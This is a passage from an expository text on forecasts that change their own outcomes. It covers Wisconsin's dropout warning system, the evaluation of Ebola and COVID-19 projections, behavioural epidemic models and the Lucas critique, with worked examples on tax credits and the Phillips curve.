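From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a system that predicted which middle-school pupils would not finish high school on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used nearly a decade of its records to find out whether the predictions affected who graduated on time. The model used more than 40 facts about each pupil, including test scores and family income, to sort pupils into low, moderate and high risk. The state advised schools to help the high-risk pupils first, so a high-risk prediction was meant to be self-defeating, by prompting help that would get the pupil to graduate on time.

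The labels predicted on-time graduation well. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. These figures do not show whether the labels had any effect, because the pupils differed before anyone labelled them.

To isolate the label's effect, the team compared pupils on either side of a cut-off. Pupils whose predicted chance of graduating was just under about 75.5% received a high-risk label, and those just over it received a moderate-risk label. The two groups are otherwise almost the same, so a jump in graduation at the cut-off is probably due to the label. Among 1,888 pupils close to the cut-off, a high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). At the cut-off between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points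 (−2.7 to 7.1).

There is probably a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with none. An effect of 4.8 points would matter a good deal to schools, because it is roughly the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. It would still be a small source of forecast error.

The system's scores were off by much more than that, and always too pessimistic. For instance, white pupils with a score of about 35% graduated about 80% of the time. Successful warnings could explain some of this error. As Kim and Perdomo (2023) point out in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, a correct warning looks wrong afterwards if the school acts on it and the help works. But the gap of 45 points is far larger than any value in the confidence interval, so most of the error had another cause, unless a label helped pupils with very low scores much more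 than those at the cut-off.

Retraining was also slow. The state fitted the model for 2020–21 to pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, because it had to wait for them to reach graduation age. The first scores date from 2013–14, so the training data mixed pupils the system had scored with pupils it had not. A theorem about where retraining ends up is of limited use if each round takes five years or more and the schools change in the meantime.

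A randomised trial of a different warning system supports the cautious reading. It covered 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states, and about half the schools received the system. After a year, the Institute of Education Sciences, part of the US Department of Education, reported effects on chronic absence and course failure but not on other outcomes, such as suspensions. One year was too short to measure graduation.

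Better forecasts might not have helped Wisconsin much either. Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could have done at least as well by directing help to whole schools and districts, without using any information about individual pupils. Five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts in the state.

### Measuring reactions by assigning forecasts at random

The comparison at the cut-off was imprecise partly because it had to separate the effect of the label from the trend in the scores. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a more direct test that an institution can run before training a model. The institution assigns each person one of two forecasts by coin toss, acts on the forecast as it normally would, and checks whether outcomes differ between the groups. Since the forecast doesn't depend on the person, a difference between the groups shows a reaction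 to the forecast. The Redfin trial and the poll experiment also randomized what people saw.

Gower-Winter and Krempl give a formula for the number of people needed in each group:

N = 3.841 × (2s − s²) / 2(α₁ − α₀)²

where α₀ and α₁ are the shares of people with the outcome in the two groups, s is their sum, and 3.841 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level. If 83% of pupils graduate with one label and 87.8% with the other, which is the estimated effect in Wisconsin, N is about 420. If the effect is only one percentage point, N is about 10,600. These are minimum figures. At exactly this size, the test would miss a real effect about half the time, and a school that wanted to detect it four times out of five would need roughly twice as many pupils.

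Weak reactions can therefore go undetected in any trial of realistic size. Gower-Winter and Krempl call such cases "regions of indistinguishability". Their test also assumes that the forecast affects everyone in the same way. If a high-risk label encouraged half the pupils and discouraged the other half equally, the groups would look the same. Gower-Winter and Krempl checked the method in simulations and on real datasets to which they had added artificial reactions, then ran a case study on the public Open Bandits dataset. In a school, the test would mean telling counsellors that some struggling pupils were at low risk, which few parents would accept.

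Anyone who can collect such data can use them for more than detection. Kim and Perdomo study *outcome performativity*, in which a forecast changes a person's outcome but not the facts that went into the forecast. A warning can affect whether a pupil graduates, for example, but not last year's test scores. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, treats this as a special case in which the model affects people only through its prediction about them. In this setting, Kim and Perdomo show how to use data from randomly assigned decisions to train a single model that gives near-optimal decisions for many different goals. Their method does not assume that reactions are smooth. A school could use the model to forecast dropouts as accurately as possible or to prevent as many as possible, and compare the two. The method does not cover the bank whose applicants open or close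 credit lines to improve their scores, because those applicants also change the model's inputs.

### What the distribution map leaves out

The distribution map describes how people respond to each model, but not why. Miller and colleagues note that their conditions apply to the map and do not directly constrain individual behavior. This helps when people's motives are unknown, because the theorems hold whether borrowers are shrewd or confused, provided the map meets the conditions.

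It also means that someone has to discover the map by deploying models and watching what happens. The sensitivity ε in the retraining theorem is an upper bound over every pair of possible models. A bank that has tried three models can work out how strongly its customers reacted to those three, but a fourth might provoke a much stronger reaction. The bank therefore needs some other reason to be confident that ε is below γ/β.

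Perdomo and colleagues also require the map to stay fixed, so that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. The residents of the flood plain violate this requirement because they build more houses after twenty dry winters than after two, even if the policy for the gates hasn't changed. A modeller could include the residents' trust in the model's state, but would then need a theory of how trust grows.

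*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that nobody systematically collected data on what Wisconsin schools did for pupils labelled high-risk. The 4.8 points might have come from tutoring, from a counsellor's phone calls or from chance. If schools cut their tutoring budgets, the state could not tell from its estimate whether the labels would still help.

One branch of the field, *strategic classification*, does model why people react. It assumes that each applicant changes their features whenever the gain from a better score exceeds the cost of the change, as the simulated borrowers did. The modeller derives the distribution map from those gains and costs. If the bank begins to check what applicants tell it, which raises the cost of a false statement, the modeller can calculate a new map without waiting for new data. The calculation is only as accurate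 as the assumed gains and costs, and it fails if those change along with the bank's rules.

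## Checking forecasts that change the outcome, as in epidemics

Researchers could use Wisconsin's records to compare pupils on either side of a cut-off, but a country in an epidemic gets only one response and one outcome. Suppose a health agency with an accurate model projects 10,000 deaths if nobody changes their behaviour. The government closes bars and offices, and 1,000 people die. The agency seems to have been wrong by a factor of ten. A rival agency with a poor model, which projected 1,000 deaths if nobody changed their behaviour, seems to have been right.

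The first agency is in the same position as a school whose dropout warnings work. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives disease forecasts as an example of the problem. Performative risk doesn't distinguish between the two agencies either, because each forecast misses by 9,000 deaths when the government follows it. If the government had listened only to the rival, it would have done nothing and 10,000 people would have died.

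Let Y(0) be the number of deaths if nobody reacts, Y(1) the number after the actual response, and m the model's projection of Y(0). Then

m − Y(1) = [m − Y(0)] + [Y(0) − Y(1)]

The first bracket is the model's error, and the second is the number of deaths the response prevented. Death records let us calculate only the left-hand side. The equation becomes 9,000 = 0 + 9,000 for the accurate agency and 0 = −9,000 + 9,000 for its rival.

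Epidemiologists therefore distinguish between a forecast of what will happen and a *scenario projection* of what would happen if contacts, vaccination or policy followed a given path. A projection can be correct even if its assumptions never come true, but then it cannot be checked directly against the outcome.

### The Ebola projection of September 2014

On 26 September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues. They had fitted a spreadsheet model to the cases that Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported up to late August. They projected that, without additional interventions or changes in community behaviour, the two West African countries would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after a correction for unreported cases.

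The model sorts patients by how well others are protected from them. A patient at home without isolation infects 0.3 people a day. That falls to 0.03 for a patient in the community with precautions and a safe burial if needed, and to 0.02 in a treatment unit. Patients are infectious for six days, so each infects 1.8 others on average without isolation and about 0.15 with it. In late August, the model had 18% of Liberian patients in the two safer settings, which gives

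0.82 × 1.8 + 0.18 × 0.15 ≈ 1.5

new infections per case, and the epidemic grows. With 70% of patients in the safer settings, the figure is 0.3 × 1.8 + 0.7 × 0.15 ≈ 0.65, and the epidemic shrinks. The break-even point is just under half.

Meltzer and colleagues also modeled a scenario in which that share rose from 18% to 70% between late August and late December. The epidemic would then be almost over by 20 January. They added that the higher projections would become very unlikely as governments carried out measures they had already promised.

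CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compared the projections with reported cases. Assuming no new interventions, the model had projected about 226,000 cases in Liberia by 27 December 2014, but the country had reported 8,012. For Sierra Leone, it had projected about 7,600, and the country had reported 9,409.

The isolation scenario came closest to what happened in Liberia, where weekly cases fell from about 600 in mid-September to between 100 and 150 by the end of December. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) credits new treatment units, home care kits, education and changes in behaviour. But checking the scenario properly would require weekly figures for the share of patients in isolation, which the comparison with events doesn't include. The scenario fits Sierra Leone poorly. The country was still reporting about 500 cases a week in late December, less than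 four weeks before its epidemic should have been nearly over.

The Liberian gap of 218,000 cases could be mostly model error or mostly the effect of the response. Small differences in growth rate compound over four months. Meltzer and colleagues estimated that Liberian cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days, which over 120 days would multiply them by anything from 64 to 256. The published projection can't have turned the epidemic around, because weekly cases in Liberia peaked about ten days before it came out. People were presumably reacting to Ebola itself and to relief efforts already under way.

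Sierra Leone is more informative because the model's error there has the opposite sign. If the response prevented any cases, there would have been more than 9,409 reported cases without it, so the model's projection of 7,600 was too low. Better counting could explain the error. CDC first assumed 2.5 true cases for every reported one, and later lowered the factor for Sierra Leone to 2.0. With these factors, the projection corresponds to 19,000 true cases and the outcome to about 18,800. The model would then have been about right if the response had prevented few cases by December. This is possible because Camacho, Kucharski and colleagues (2015), in *Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone*, report that extra beds arrived during December, when new cases declined in many areas.

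The model was more accurate over short periods. It was 9% too high for Liberia eleven days after the last data used, and 7% too low for Sierra Leone after sixteen days. Many of the people who fell ill in those days had caught the virus before anyone could react to the latest figures. This check supports the estimated growth rate at the end of August, but not the assumption that it would continue until January. Meltzer and colleagues themselves suggested limiting such projections to about three months. Another model from 2014, described in *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia*, let the rates of hospitalisation and safe burial change over time instead of holding behaviour constant.

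### Imperial College's Report 9

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, which became known as Report 9. They simulated individuals who meet at home, at school, at work and in the community. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people would die. They projected 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States in the "unlikely" absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in behaviour.

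The alternatives fell into two groups, *mitigation* and *suppression*. Mitigation would slow the epidemic without stopping it, by isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping people over 70 apart from others. It would roughly halve deaths, to about 250,000 in Great Britain, but demand for intensive care would still be at least eight times capacity. Suppression would push new infections per case below one. If the government added distancing for everyone and school closures to isolation and quarantine, switching the two added measures on and off according to the number of intensive care cases, Great Britain would have between 8,700 and 39,000 deaths over two years, depending on how early the government acted. Without school closures, the range would be 85,000 to 98,000.

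A week later the British government, which had already closed schools, told people to stay at home. The closest scenario was therefore suppression with all the measures, although the lockdown also kept many people from their workplaces. By March 2022, the United Kingdom had recorded roughly 160,000 deaths within 28 days of a positive test, far above the range projected for full suppression and far below the figure for no action. This death toll does not refute either projection, because the government did not follow the simulated schedule, more transmissible variants appeared, and vaccines arrived within the first year.

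In the United States, where states chose different measures, authorities recorded nearly a million deaths over the same two years. Ferguson and colleagues had projected 1.1 to 1.2 million under a three-month mitigation plan. The country did not carry out that plan, so the similar totals are weak evidence for the model.

Critics who compare the projected 510,000 deaths with the actual death toll are comparing a projection for one course of action with the result of another. Defenders who credit lockdown with the whole difference make a similar mistake, since they assume that the projection was right and that nobody would have stayed at home voluntarily. In *CovidSim Report 9*, Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon published the files needed to reproduce the report's tables, and the files received an independent certificate of reproducibility. That makes it less likely that the numbers came from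 a coding error, but it doesn't show whether people would have behaved as the code assumes.

### An epidemic model in which people react

The effect of voluntary caution can be very large even in a simple model. The standard SIR model divides a population into the shares who are susceptible (s), infectious (i) and recovered (r):

ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi

Here β is the rate at which an infectious person would infect others if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the rate of recovery. Their ratio, R₀ = β/γ, is the number of people one case infects at the start. Infections peak when s has fallen to 1/R₀, and the share of people infectious at that point is 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀. With R₀ = 2.4, that share is 22%.

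Now suppose that people cut their contacts as deaths rise:

β = β₀ / (1 + D/H)

where D is the number of deaths per day per million people, and H is the number at which people halve their contacts. Suppose also that people are infectious for five days on average, that 0.9% of them die, and that deaths follow without delay. If 1% of the population is infectious, there are then 18 deaths a day per million. The results for R₀ = 2.4 are:

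| How people react | Infectious at the peak | Deaths per day per million at the peak | Ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 22% | 393 | 88% |
| Contacts halve at 36 deaths | 2.2% | 40 | 60% |
| Contacts halve at 18 deaths | 1.2% | 22 | 59% |

Caution lowers the peak by a factor of 10 or 18. It lowers the total number of infections much less, because people relax as deaths fall and the epidemic then continues for well over a year. The values of H are invented, and the peak is very sensitive to them. Doubling H nearly doubles the peak, whereas raising R₀ from 2.4 to 2.6 in the model without reactions raises the peak only from 22% to 25%.

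Early data barely help to estimate H. When one person in 10,000 is infectious, contacts in the most cautious population are only 1% below normal, so all three versions produce almost the same curve. Any of them will therefore fit the first few weeks of data well.

*Network Behavioral-Feedback SIR Epidemic Model* (2025) traces the first model of this type to Capasso and Serio in 1978. They showed that if the infection rate falls as the infected share rises, the epidemic still has a single peak. Delayed reactions can change this. If people respond to last month's deaths, they stay careless while infections climb and cautious after infections start to fall. According to *Behavior-induced oscillations in epidemic outbreaks with distributed memory* (2025), studies have commonly found that such delays can produce repeated waves even without seasonal effects or fading immunity.

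Researchers have rarely checked whether adding behaviour improves forecasts. Hong, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, cite a review of COVID-19 models that generate behaviour internally, in which 68% of the studies fitted their models to data but only 25% compared forecasts with data. Their own model includes people who carry the virus but are not yet infectious. It also tracks the share x of people who comply with distancing, and multiplies the infection rate by 1 − x. Compliance spreads when it benefits people more than ignoring the rules does, and its benefit grows as more people are infected.

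Hong and colleagues fitted the incentives to 120 days of hospital data from each of four US states in 2020, then forecast the next 60 and 90 days. In Texas, Arizona and California, the typical error was 31% to 56% lower than that of a seasonal model without behaviour. In Colorado, the two models did about equally well at 60 days, and the one without behaviour was slightly better at 90. Modelling behaviour added little there because the seasonal change in transmission was enough to produce the next wave.

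These gains may overstate the value of modelling behaviour. The coupled model had four numbers fitted to each state's epidemic, while the comparison model took its disease parameters from the literature, so some of the improvement could come from the extra fitting alone. The estimated incentives also shifted as the researchers added data. In Texas, the estimates from 90 days of data implied growing waves, while those from 120 days implied shrinking ones. Hong and colleagues did not model government orders separately, so the "incentives" may partly reflect changes in the rules.

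### Scoring only the scenarios that came close

Researchers can separate a model's error from the effect of the response by waiting to see which assumptions came true and scoring only the projections that made them. Projections from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub can be checked this way. The hub asked teams of modellers to project the same scenarios, usually in sets of four that combined two levels of one uncertain factor (such as vaccine uptake) with two levels of another (such as how easily a variant spreads).

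Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, evaluated 14 rounds of scenarios published between February 2021 and November 2022. They discarded the weeks after an unexpected variant had taken over and, for the remaining weeks, kept only the scenarios closest to what happened, which left 31% of the total. On average, the scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks before an unexpected variant appeared.

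In the weeks that were evaluated, the hub's combined projections gave 95% ranges that contained the outcome about 79% of the time, compared with around 40% for a typical single model. The combined projections also beat a naive model that assumed current levels would persist, by 39% for hospital admissions and 58% for deaths. They did worse than forecasts made only four weeks ahead, which could use more recent data. They were also poor at predicting the turning points that matter most to hospitals, and correctly identified only 24% of the periods in which numbers were rising.

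If a model has the causes right, its projections should be most accurate for the scenario closest to what happened. Howerton and colleagues found this in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, a less realistic scenario, or one that continued past the arrival of a new variant, did at least as well. They concluded that the combined projection was sometimes "right" for the wrong reasons.

This method handles some reactions well. The hub's projections helped persuade officials to recommend new boosters in 2022, and the scenario that evaluators select afterwards includes any effect on uptake. The method can't handle reactions that no scenario specifies, such as people meeting less because they have read an alarming projection. Howerton and colleagues also lacked the data to judge the scenarios about distancing rules and other restrictions, so their results are weak evidence of how well the teams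 predicted behaviour. They list changing behaviour during a quiet early summer among the likely reasons the teams misjudged the Delta wave of 2021.

Evaluators can rerun a model with the policies that governments actually adopted, instead of picking the nearest scenario. Mao, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for France in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*. They gave a language model people's contact diaries from before the pandemic, along with the current rules and hospital figures, and asked which contacts each person would keep. They used the answers to set the contact rates in an epidemic model, then included its projected hospital admissions in the next week's question.

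Mao and colleagues first made forecasts from 13 successive weeks in autumn 2020, assuming that the rules would stay the same. They scored each forecast by a measure that penalises both wide ranges and outcomes outside them. Averaged over four weeks, the score was 47% better than that of a model that held contact rates, estimated from mobility data, at their latest values. Forecasts made shortly before the second national lockdown had the largest errors. When the researchers gave the model the rules that France later adopted, but not the later admissions, the average error was 2.8% after one week and 21.7% after four.

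This is a fairer test of a projection than comparing it with events under a policy it didn't assume, but it covers only the policies that France chose. Mao and colleagues project 46% more admissions over four weeks if France had kept its late-October rules instead of locking down, and they acknowledge that nobody can check this figure directly. The language models may also have read about the French epidemic during training. Hiding the dates and the disease's name made little difference to the results, but only a test on a new epidemic could rule out that the models drew on what they had read.

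### How many lives lockdowns saved

Comparing countries or regions can partly substitute for the missing outcome Y(0) if otherwise similar places responded differently. In 2020, Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues tried this in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*. They used deaths in 11 countries to infer how fast the virus had been spreading, and attributed changes in its spread to government measures. They estimated that lockdowns cut transmission by 81%, and that all the measures together had prevented about 3.1 million deaths by early May.

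The 3.1 million is an estimate of Y(0) − Y(1), and Y(0) comes from the model. Flaxman and colleagues assumed that without government measures the virus would have kept spreading at its initial rate, slowed only by growing immunity. They noted that people would have changed their behaviour anyway, so the figure for deaths without intervention was too high.

Soltesz and colleagues published a critique in the same journal later that year. They ran simulations with the original code and concluded that it could not reliably separate the effect of lockdown from the effects of school closures, bans on public events and other measures. They did not dispute that the measures had slowed the virus. Flaxman and colleagues defended their finding on lockdowns in a reply.

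In 2021, Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues compared the European model with another Imperial College model, which based transmission on how much people moved around. The second model fitted the data better, and in it lockdown appeared to have little or no benefit, because transmission had typically fallen a long way before lockdown began. But lockdowns work largely by reducing movement, so a model that already includes movement leaves less of the fall in transmission for lockdown to explain.

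The dispute is hard to settle with these data because most of the countries introduced several measures within a few weeks, while frightened people were already staying at home. The eleven countries acted in nearly the same order at nearly the same time, so they provide far fewer than eleven independent comparisons. The evidence that contacts fell and that this saved many lives is much stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of how much was due to government measures and how much to voluntary caution.

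### Testing one mechanism at a time

A model's individual assumptions are often easier to check than its overall forecast. Report 9 estimated 510,000 deaths by projecting that 81% of people would be infected and assuming that 0.9% of them would die. Researchers can check the 0.9% figure using death records and blood tests for past infection, whatever the government does. Tracing patients' contacts could show whether isolation cuts infections from 1.8 per patient to about 0.15, as the Ebola model assumes.

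Behavioural assumptions are harder to check in advance. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that half of households would comply with quarantine, and that general distancing would cut contacts outside home, school and work by 75%. Surveys can measure both, but only once the rules are in force, and a figure from the first month may not hold in the sixth. Mao and colleagues had no regular contact surveys from France for the period they studied, so they compared their contact rates with estimates based on mobility data. A fatality rate measured under one set of rules will usually carry over to another if patients get the same care, but a compliance rate may not, because people decide whether to comply partly based on the rules.

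## The Lucas critique

In the 1960s, governments planned taxes and spending with large statistical models of the economy. The models had equations for how much households spend, how much firms invest and how fast prices rise, and economists estimated the numbers in these equations from past data. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) argued that these numbers reflect what people chose to do under the policy of the time, and that people may choose differently under a different one. Economists call a number that stays the same when policy changes a *structural parameter*. The model builders treated their estimates as structural, but Lucas argued that most of the estimates could not be.

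### The argument

The standard practice that Lucas criticised represents the economy by an equation of the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

where y is the state of the economy (output, prices and so on), x is whatever affects it from outside, including tax rates and other policy instruments, and ε is random noise. The list θ contains the numbers that economists estimate. To evaluate a policy, they choose future values for x, keep θ as it is, and calculate what happens to y.

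The case against this runs as follows:

1. The numbers in θ summarise people's decision rules, such as how much of an extra dollar a household spends.
2. The best decision rule depends on what people expect, including what they expect the government to do.
3. When the government changes its policy, people's expectations of it change too.
4. So θ changes with policy, and a simulation that keeps θ fixed will give the wrong answer.

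A household that gets a tax cut must guess whether the cut will last before deciding how much to spend. Keeping θ fixed means assuming that households will keep making the same guess after the government changes how it sets taxes. Even a perfect estimate of θ would not remove this error, because the true value of θ changes when the policy does.

Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, gives an example from American football. A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards, and it usually kicks the ball away on the fourth if it is in its own half. Someone who has watched the Houston Oilers do this all season can safely predict that they will do it again next week. But if the league gives every team six downs, Houston will stop kicking on the fourth. Anyone who knows the game can predict this change, but not from the season's statistics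 alone.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't determine how much θ changes. People who act from habit, or who don't notice the new policy, may go on as before. The size of the change also depends on how far people's best choice moves, and Lucas used worked examples to show that it could move a long way.

### Why good forecasts are not evidence

Lucas argued that a model's success in short-term forecasting is unrelated to whether it can evaluate policy. The big models forecast well a few quarters ahead, and their builders took this as evidence that the models could also compare policies. That would be reasonable if the parameters θ stayed fixed when policy changed, since a model with accurate estimates of θ would then do both jobs well.

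Lucas took his evidence from how forecasters worked. They ignored data from before 1947, although more data should always help if θ is fixed, especially data from unusual times. They also kept re-estimating their equations. If an equation's recent predictions had been too high, they lowered its constant term by the average error. The Wharton model's operators got better forecasts with these adjustments than from the published equations alone.

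These habits make sense if θ drifts. In a model by the economists Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott, θ takes a small random step each period. Suppose the typical step is 0.01 per quarter. Last quarter's estimate is then wrong by about 0.01 today, but an estimate from 100 quarters ago is wrong by about 0.1, and the error grows without limit. A forecaster who re-estimates every quarter avoids the large error, but someone simulating a policy over 25 years does not. Similarly, a bank that regularly retrains its loan model can keep up with its customers' reactions without being able to predict them.

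Lucas accepted that some of the drift came from causes such as new technology, but he thought part of it came from people adapting to changes in the economy and in policy. If so, a new policy would move θ systematically, and a model that treated the drift as random would not capture that shift.

Lucas and Sargent (1978) also argue in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics* that economists can forecast next year by extrapolating past patterns if policy continues as before. But to compare policies, they need to know which numbers in their models will stay the same and how the others will change, and they can't learn that from a close fit to past data.

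### A tax credit that firms expect to end

An investment tax credit refunds part of what a firm pays for new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated in 1967 how such tax measures affect investment, and Lucas considered their work the best of its kind. But their method treats every tax change as permanent. A government that uses a credit to fight a recession wants firms to see it as temporary, so that they buy equipment now instead of later.

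Suppose a machine costs 1 dollar and the credit refunds a fraction c of that. Let r be the yearly cost of capital and δ the fraction of the machine that wears out each year. A firm that buys the machine pays 1 − c. A year later, a fraction 1 − δ of it is left, and this is worth what a firm would then pay for the same amount of new equipment. If the firm expects next year's credit to be c′, the cost of using the machine for one year is

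(1 + r)(1 − c) − (1 − δ)(1 − c′) = r + δ − (1 + r)c + (1 − δ)c′

This leaves out the tax on profits, which changes all the effects below by the same proportion. In Lucas's model, the amount of equipment firms want rises in proportion to the fall in this cost, so we can compare credits by how much they lower the cost.

Let q be the chance of a credit next year if there is none now, and p the chance that a credit now in force continues. Without a credit, firms expect c′ = qc, and with one they expect c′ = pc. Switching the credit on therefore lowers the yearly cost by

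[1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)] × c

If firms believe that the credit is permanent, and did not expect it beforehand, then p = 1 and q = 0, and the bracket is r + δ. If the credit comes and goes every other year, p = 0 and q = 1, and the bracket is 2 + r − δ. The second effect is larger than the first by a factor of

(2 + r − δ)/(r + δ)

Lucas took r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15 from Hall and Jorgenson, which makes this 1.99/0.29, or about 7. He thought a credit would more realistically be off for five years on average and then on for one, which means p = 0 and q = 1/5. The bracket is then 1.31, and the effect is about 4.5 times that of a credit believed to be permanent.

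For a credit of 10%, the yearly costs per dollar of equipment are:

| What firms expect | Credit off | Credit on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permanent credit, once it starts | 29.0 cents | 26.1 cents | 2.9 cents |
| Off for five years on average, on for one | 30.7 cents | 17.6 cents | 13.1 cents |
| On every other year | 37.5 cents | 17.6 cents | 19.9 cents |

The credit is 10% in every row. The temporary credit has more effect because equipment bought during the credit will be worth its full price again when the credit ends. Buying in years without a credit also becomes more expensive, because equipment bought then may lose value when the next credit arrives. Some of the extra investment is therefore spending that firms had delayed. Compared with never offering a credit, the occasional credit lowers the cost by 11.4 cents while it is on, about four times the effect of the permanent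 one, and raises it by 1.7 cents in the other years.

Lucas assumed that firms reach the amount of equipment they want within a year, and he expected a more realistic delay to reduce the ratio of 4.5 somewhat. He still thought the stimulus might be several times what Hall and Jorgenson's estimates implied. He could not say what the American credit of 1962 had done, because it was new and nobody knew what rule, if any, the government was following.

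In the theory Lucas used, households spend a fixed share of their *permanent income*, roughly the steady income that would be worth as much as everything they expect to earn. If the government announces a lasting rise in income, the theory predicts that they will spend more immediately. But an equation fitted to their past behaviour predicts that spending will rise only slowly, because in the past they had to wait to see whether each rise would last.

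If households know that extra income is temporary, the fitted equation errs in the other direction. Taylor (2013), in *The Lucas Critique and Monetary Policy*, estimated that consumers initially spent about 5 cents of each dollar of the one-off tax rebates that Americans received in 2008, compared with 21 cents of each dollar of other disposable income. An equation fitted to ordinary income would thus have overstated the immediate effect of the rebates by a factor of about four. The estimate is rough. When Taylor also allowed for the price of oil, the figures were 8 and 19 cents, close enough that the difference could be chance.

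θ can change suddenly, so economic advisers could not rely on their models to stay accurate for a few quarters, as some had hoped to do. In the household example, if the government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people's disposable income falls but they keep spending almost as much as before, so the share they spend jumps immediately.

### Why the Phillips curve has no fixed slope

The Phillips curve is the observed pattern that unemployment is low and output is high when inflation is high. Many economists in the 1960s thought that a government could use this pattern to lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman argued instead that permanently higher inflation would leave average unemployment unchanged. Economists tested this claim by simulating large macroeconomic models, and the results uniformly contradicted it. Lucas built a small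 model economy in which Phelps and Friedman are right by construction and showed that the usual tests would still reject their claim.

In this economy, sellers work in many separate markets. Each seller sees the price of their own product immediately, but not the general price level. If the price of bread rises unexpectedly, the baker can't tell whether people want more bread, which would make it worth baking more, or whether all prices are rising, which would not. The baker's best guess depends on how often each has happened before.

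Let τ² be the variance of local price movements, and σ² the variance of the general price level around what people expected. The best guess is that a fraction

h = τ²/(σ² + τ²)

of any surprise is local. If sellers raise output by b per cent for each 1% rise in what they take to be their own relative price, then for the whole economy

output above normal = b × h × (inflation − expected inflation)

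The slope of the Phillips curve is bh. Technology and tastes determine b, but h depends on how much the government lets the price level vary.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b = 1 and local prices typically move by 2%. In the old regime, inflation averages 2% and varies by about 1 point either way. Then h = 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8, and an economist who plots output against inflation finds

output above normal = 0.8 × inflation − 1.6

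This fits well for as long as the regime lasts. It also suggests that the government could keep output 3.2% above normal by raising inflation to 6% for good. Suppose the government tries this, and inflation now averages 6% and varies by about 4 points either way. Once sellers understand the new regime, h = 4/(16 + 4) = 0.2, and the relationship becomes

output above normal = 0.2 × inflation − 1.2

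At 6% inflation, output is normal. An extra point of inflation now raises output by 0.2% instead of 0.8%, because inflation has become more variable and sellers have learned that a higher price for their own product usually means higher prices for everything. The higher average inflation alone would have removed the lasting gain in output, even if the effect of an extra point had stayed at 0.8%.

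Adding past inflation to the equation doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that half of any rise in inflation usually carries over into the next year, and that sellers know this. With a slope of 0.8, the fitted equation has a coefficient of 0.8 on this year's inflation and −0.4 on last year's. Economists usually added such coefficients together to get the long-run effect. Here that would mean each extra point of inflation permanently raises output by 0.4%, although the true long-run effect in this economy is zero.

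Lucas (1973), in *Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs*, had already tested a similar model on 18 countries, using data for 1951 to 1967. He estimated how much real output rises in the same year when total spending rises by 1%. His estimate was 0.91% for the United States, where spending was fairly steady, and 0.01% for Argentina, where spending growth varied about 24 times as much. It was 0.02% for Paraguay, the only other country with very unstable spending, and between 0.29% and 0.91% for the remaining countries.

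This is strong evidence that one slope does not fit all countries, but weaker evidence for Lucas's explanation. He admitted that the sample effectively provided only two points, the unstable countries and the stable ones. Among the sixteen stable countries, his figures show little sign of the predicted pattern. Canada had the most variable spending but the third-highest estimate, and Sweden had some of the steadiest spending but tied for the lowest estimate. Argentina and Paraguay also had high average inflation, at 22% and 16% a year. If that led firms to revise their prices often, it would produce the same result without any confusion about local prices. On either explanation, a government that adopted Argentina's policy could not expect to keep America's slope. Ljungqvist (2018), in *Lucas Critique*, gives the belief that the Phillips curve offered governments a fixed trade-off as a classic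 example of the mistake.

### Evaluating rules instead of actions

Lucas proposed replacing the standard equation with a pair:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

The first equation is the government's rule for setting its policy instruments. The numbers in λ describe the rule, and η is the unpredictable part of the government's behaviour. Changing λ affects the economy directly, through different taxes or interest rates, and indirectly, because people respond to the new rule with new values of θ. The function θ(λ) describes this response.

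For the tax credit, λ consists of the size of the credit and the chances p and q, and the bracket 1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ) is the part of θ(λ) that the example needs. For the Phillips curve, λ contains the average and the variance of inflation, and θ(λ) gives the slope and the constant term. Both functions depend on numbers that Lucas took to be structural, such as the rate at which machines wear out and the size of local price movements. Economists have since tested whether such numbers really stay fixed.

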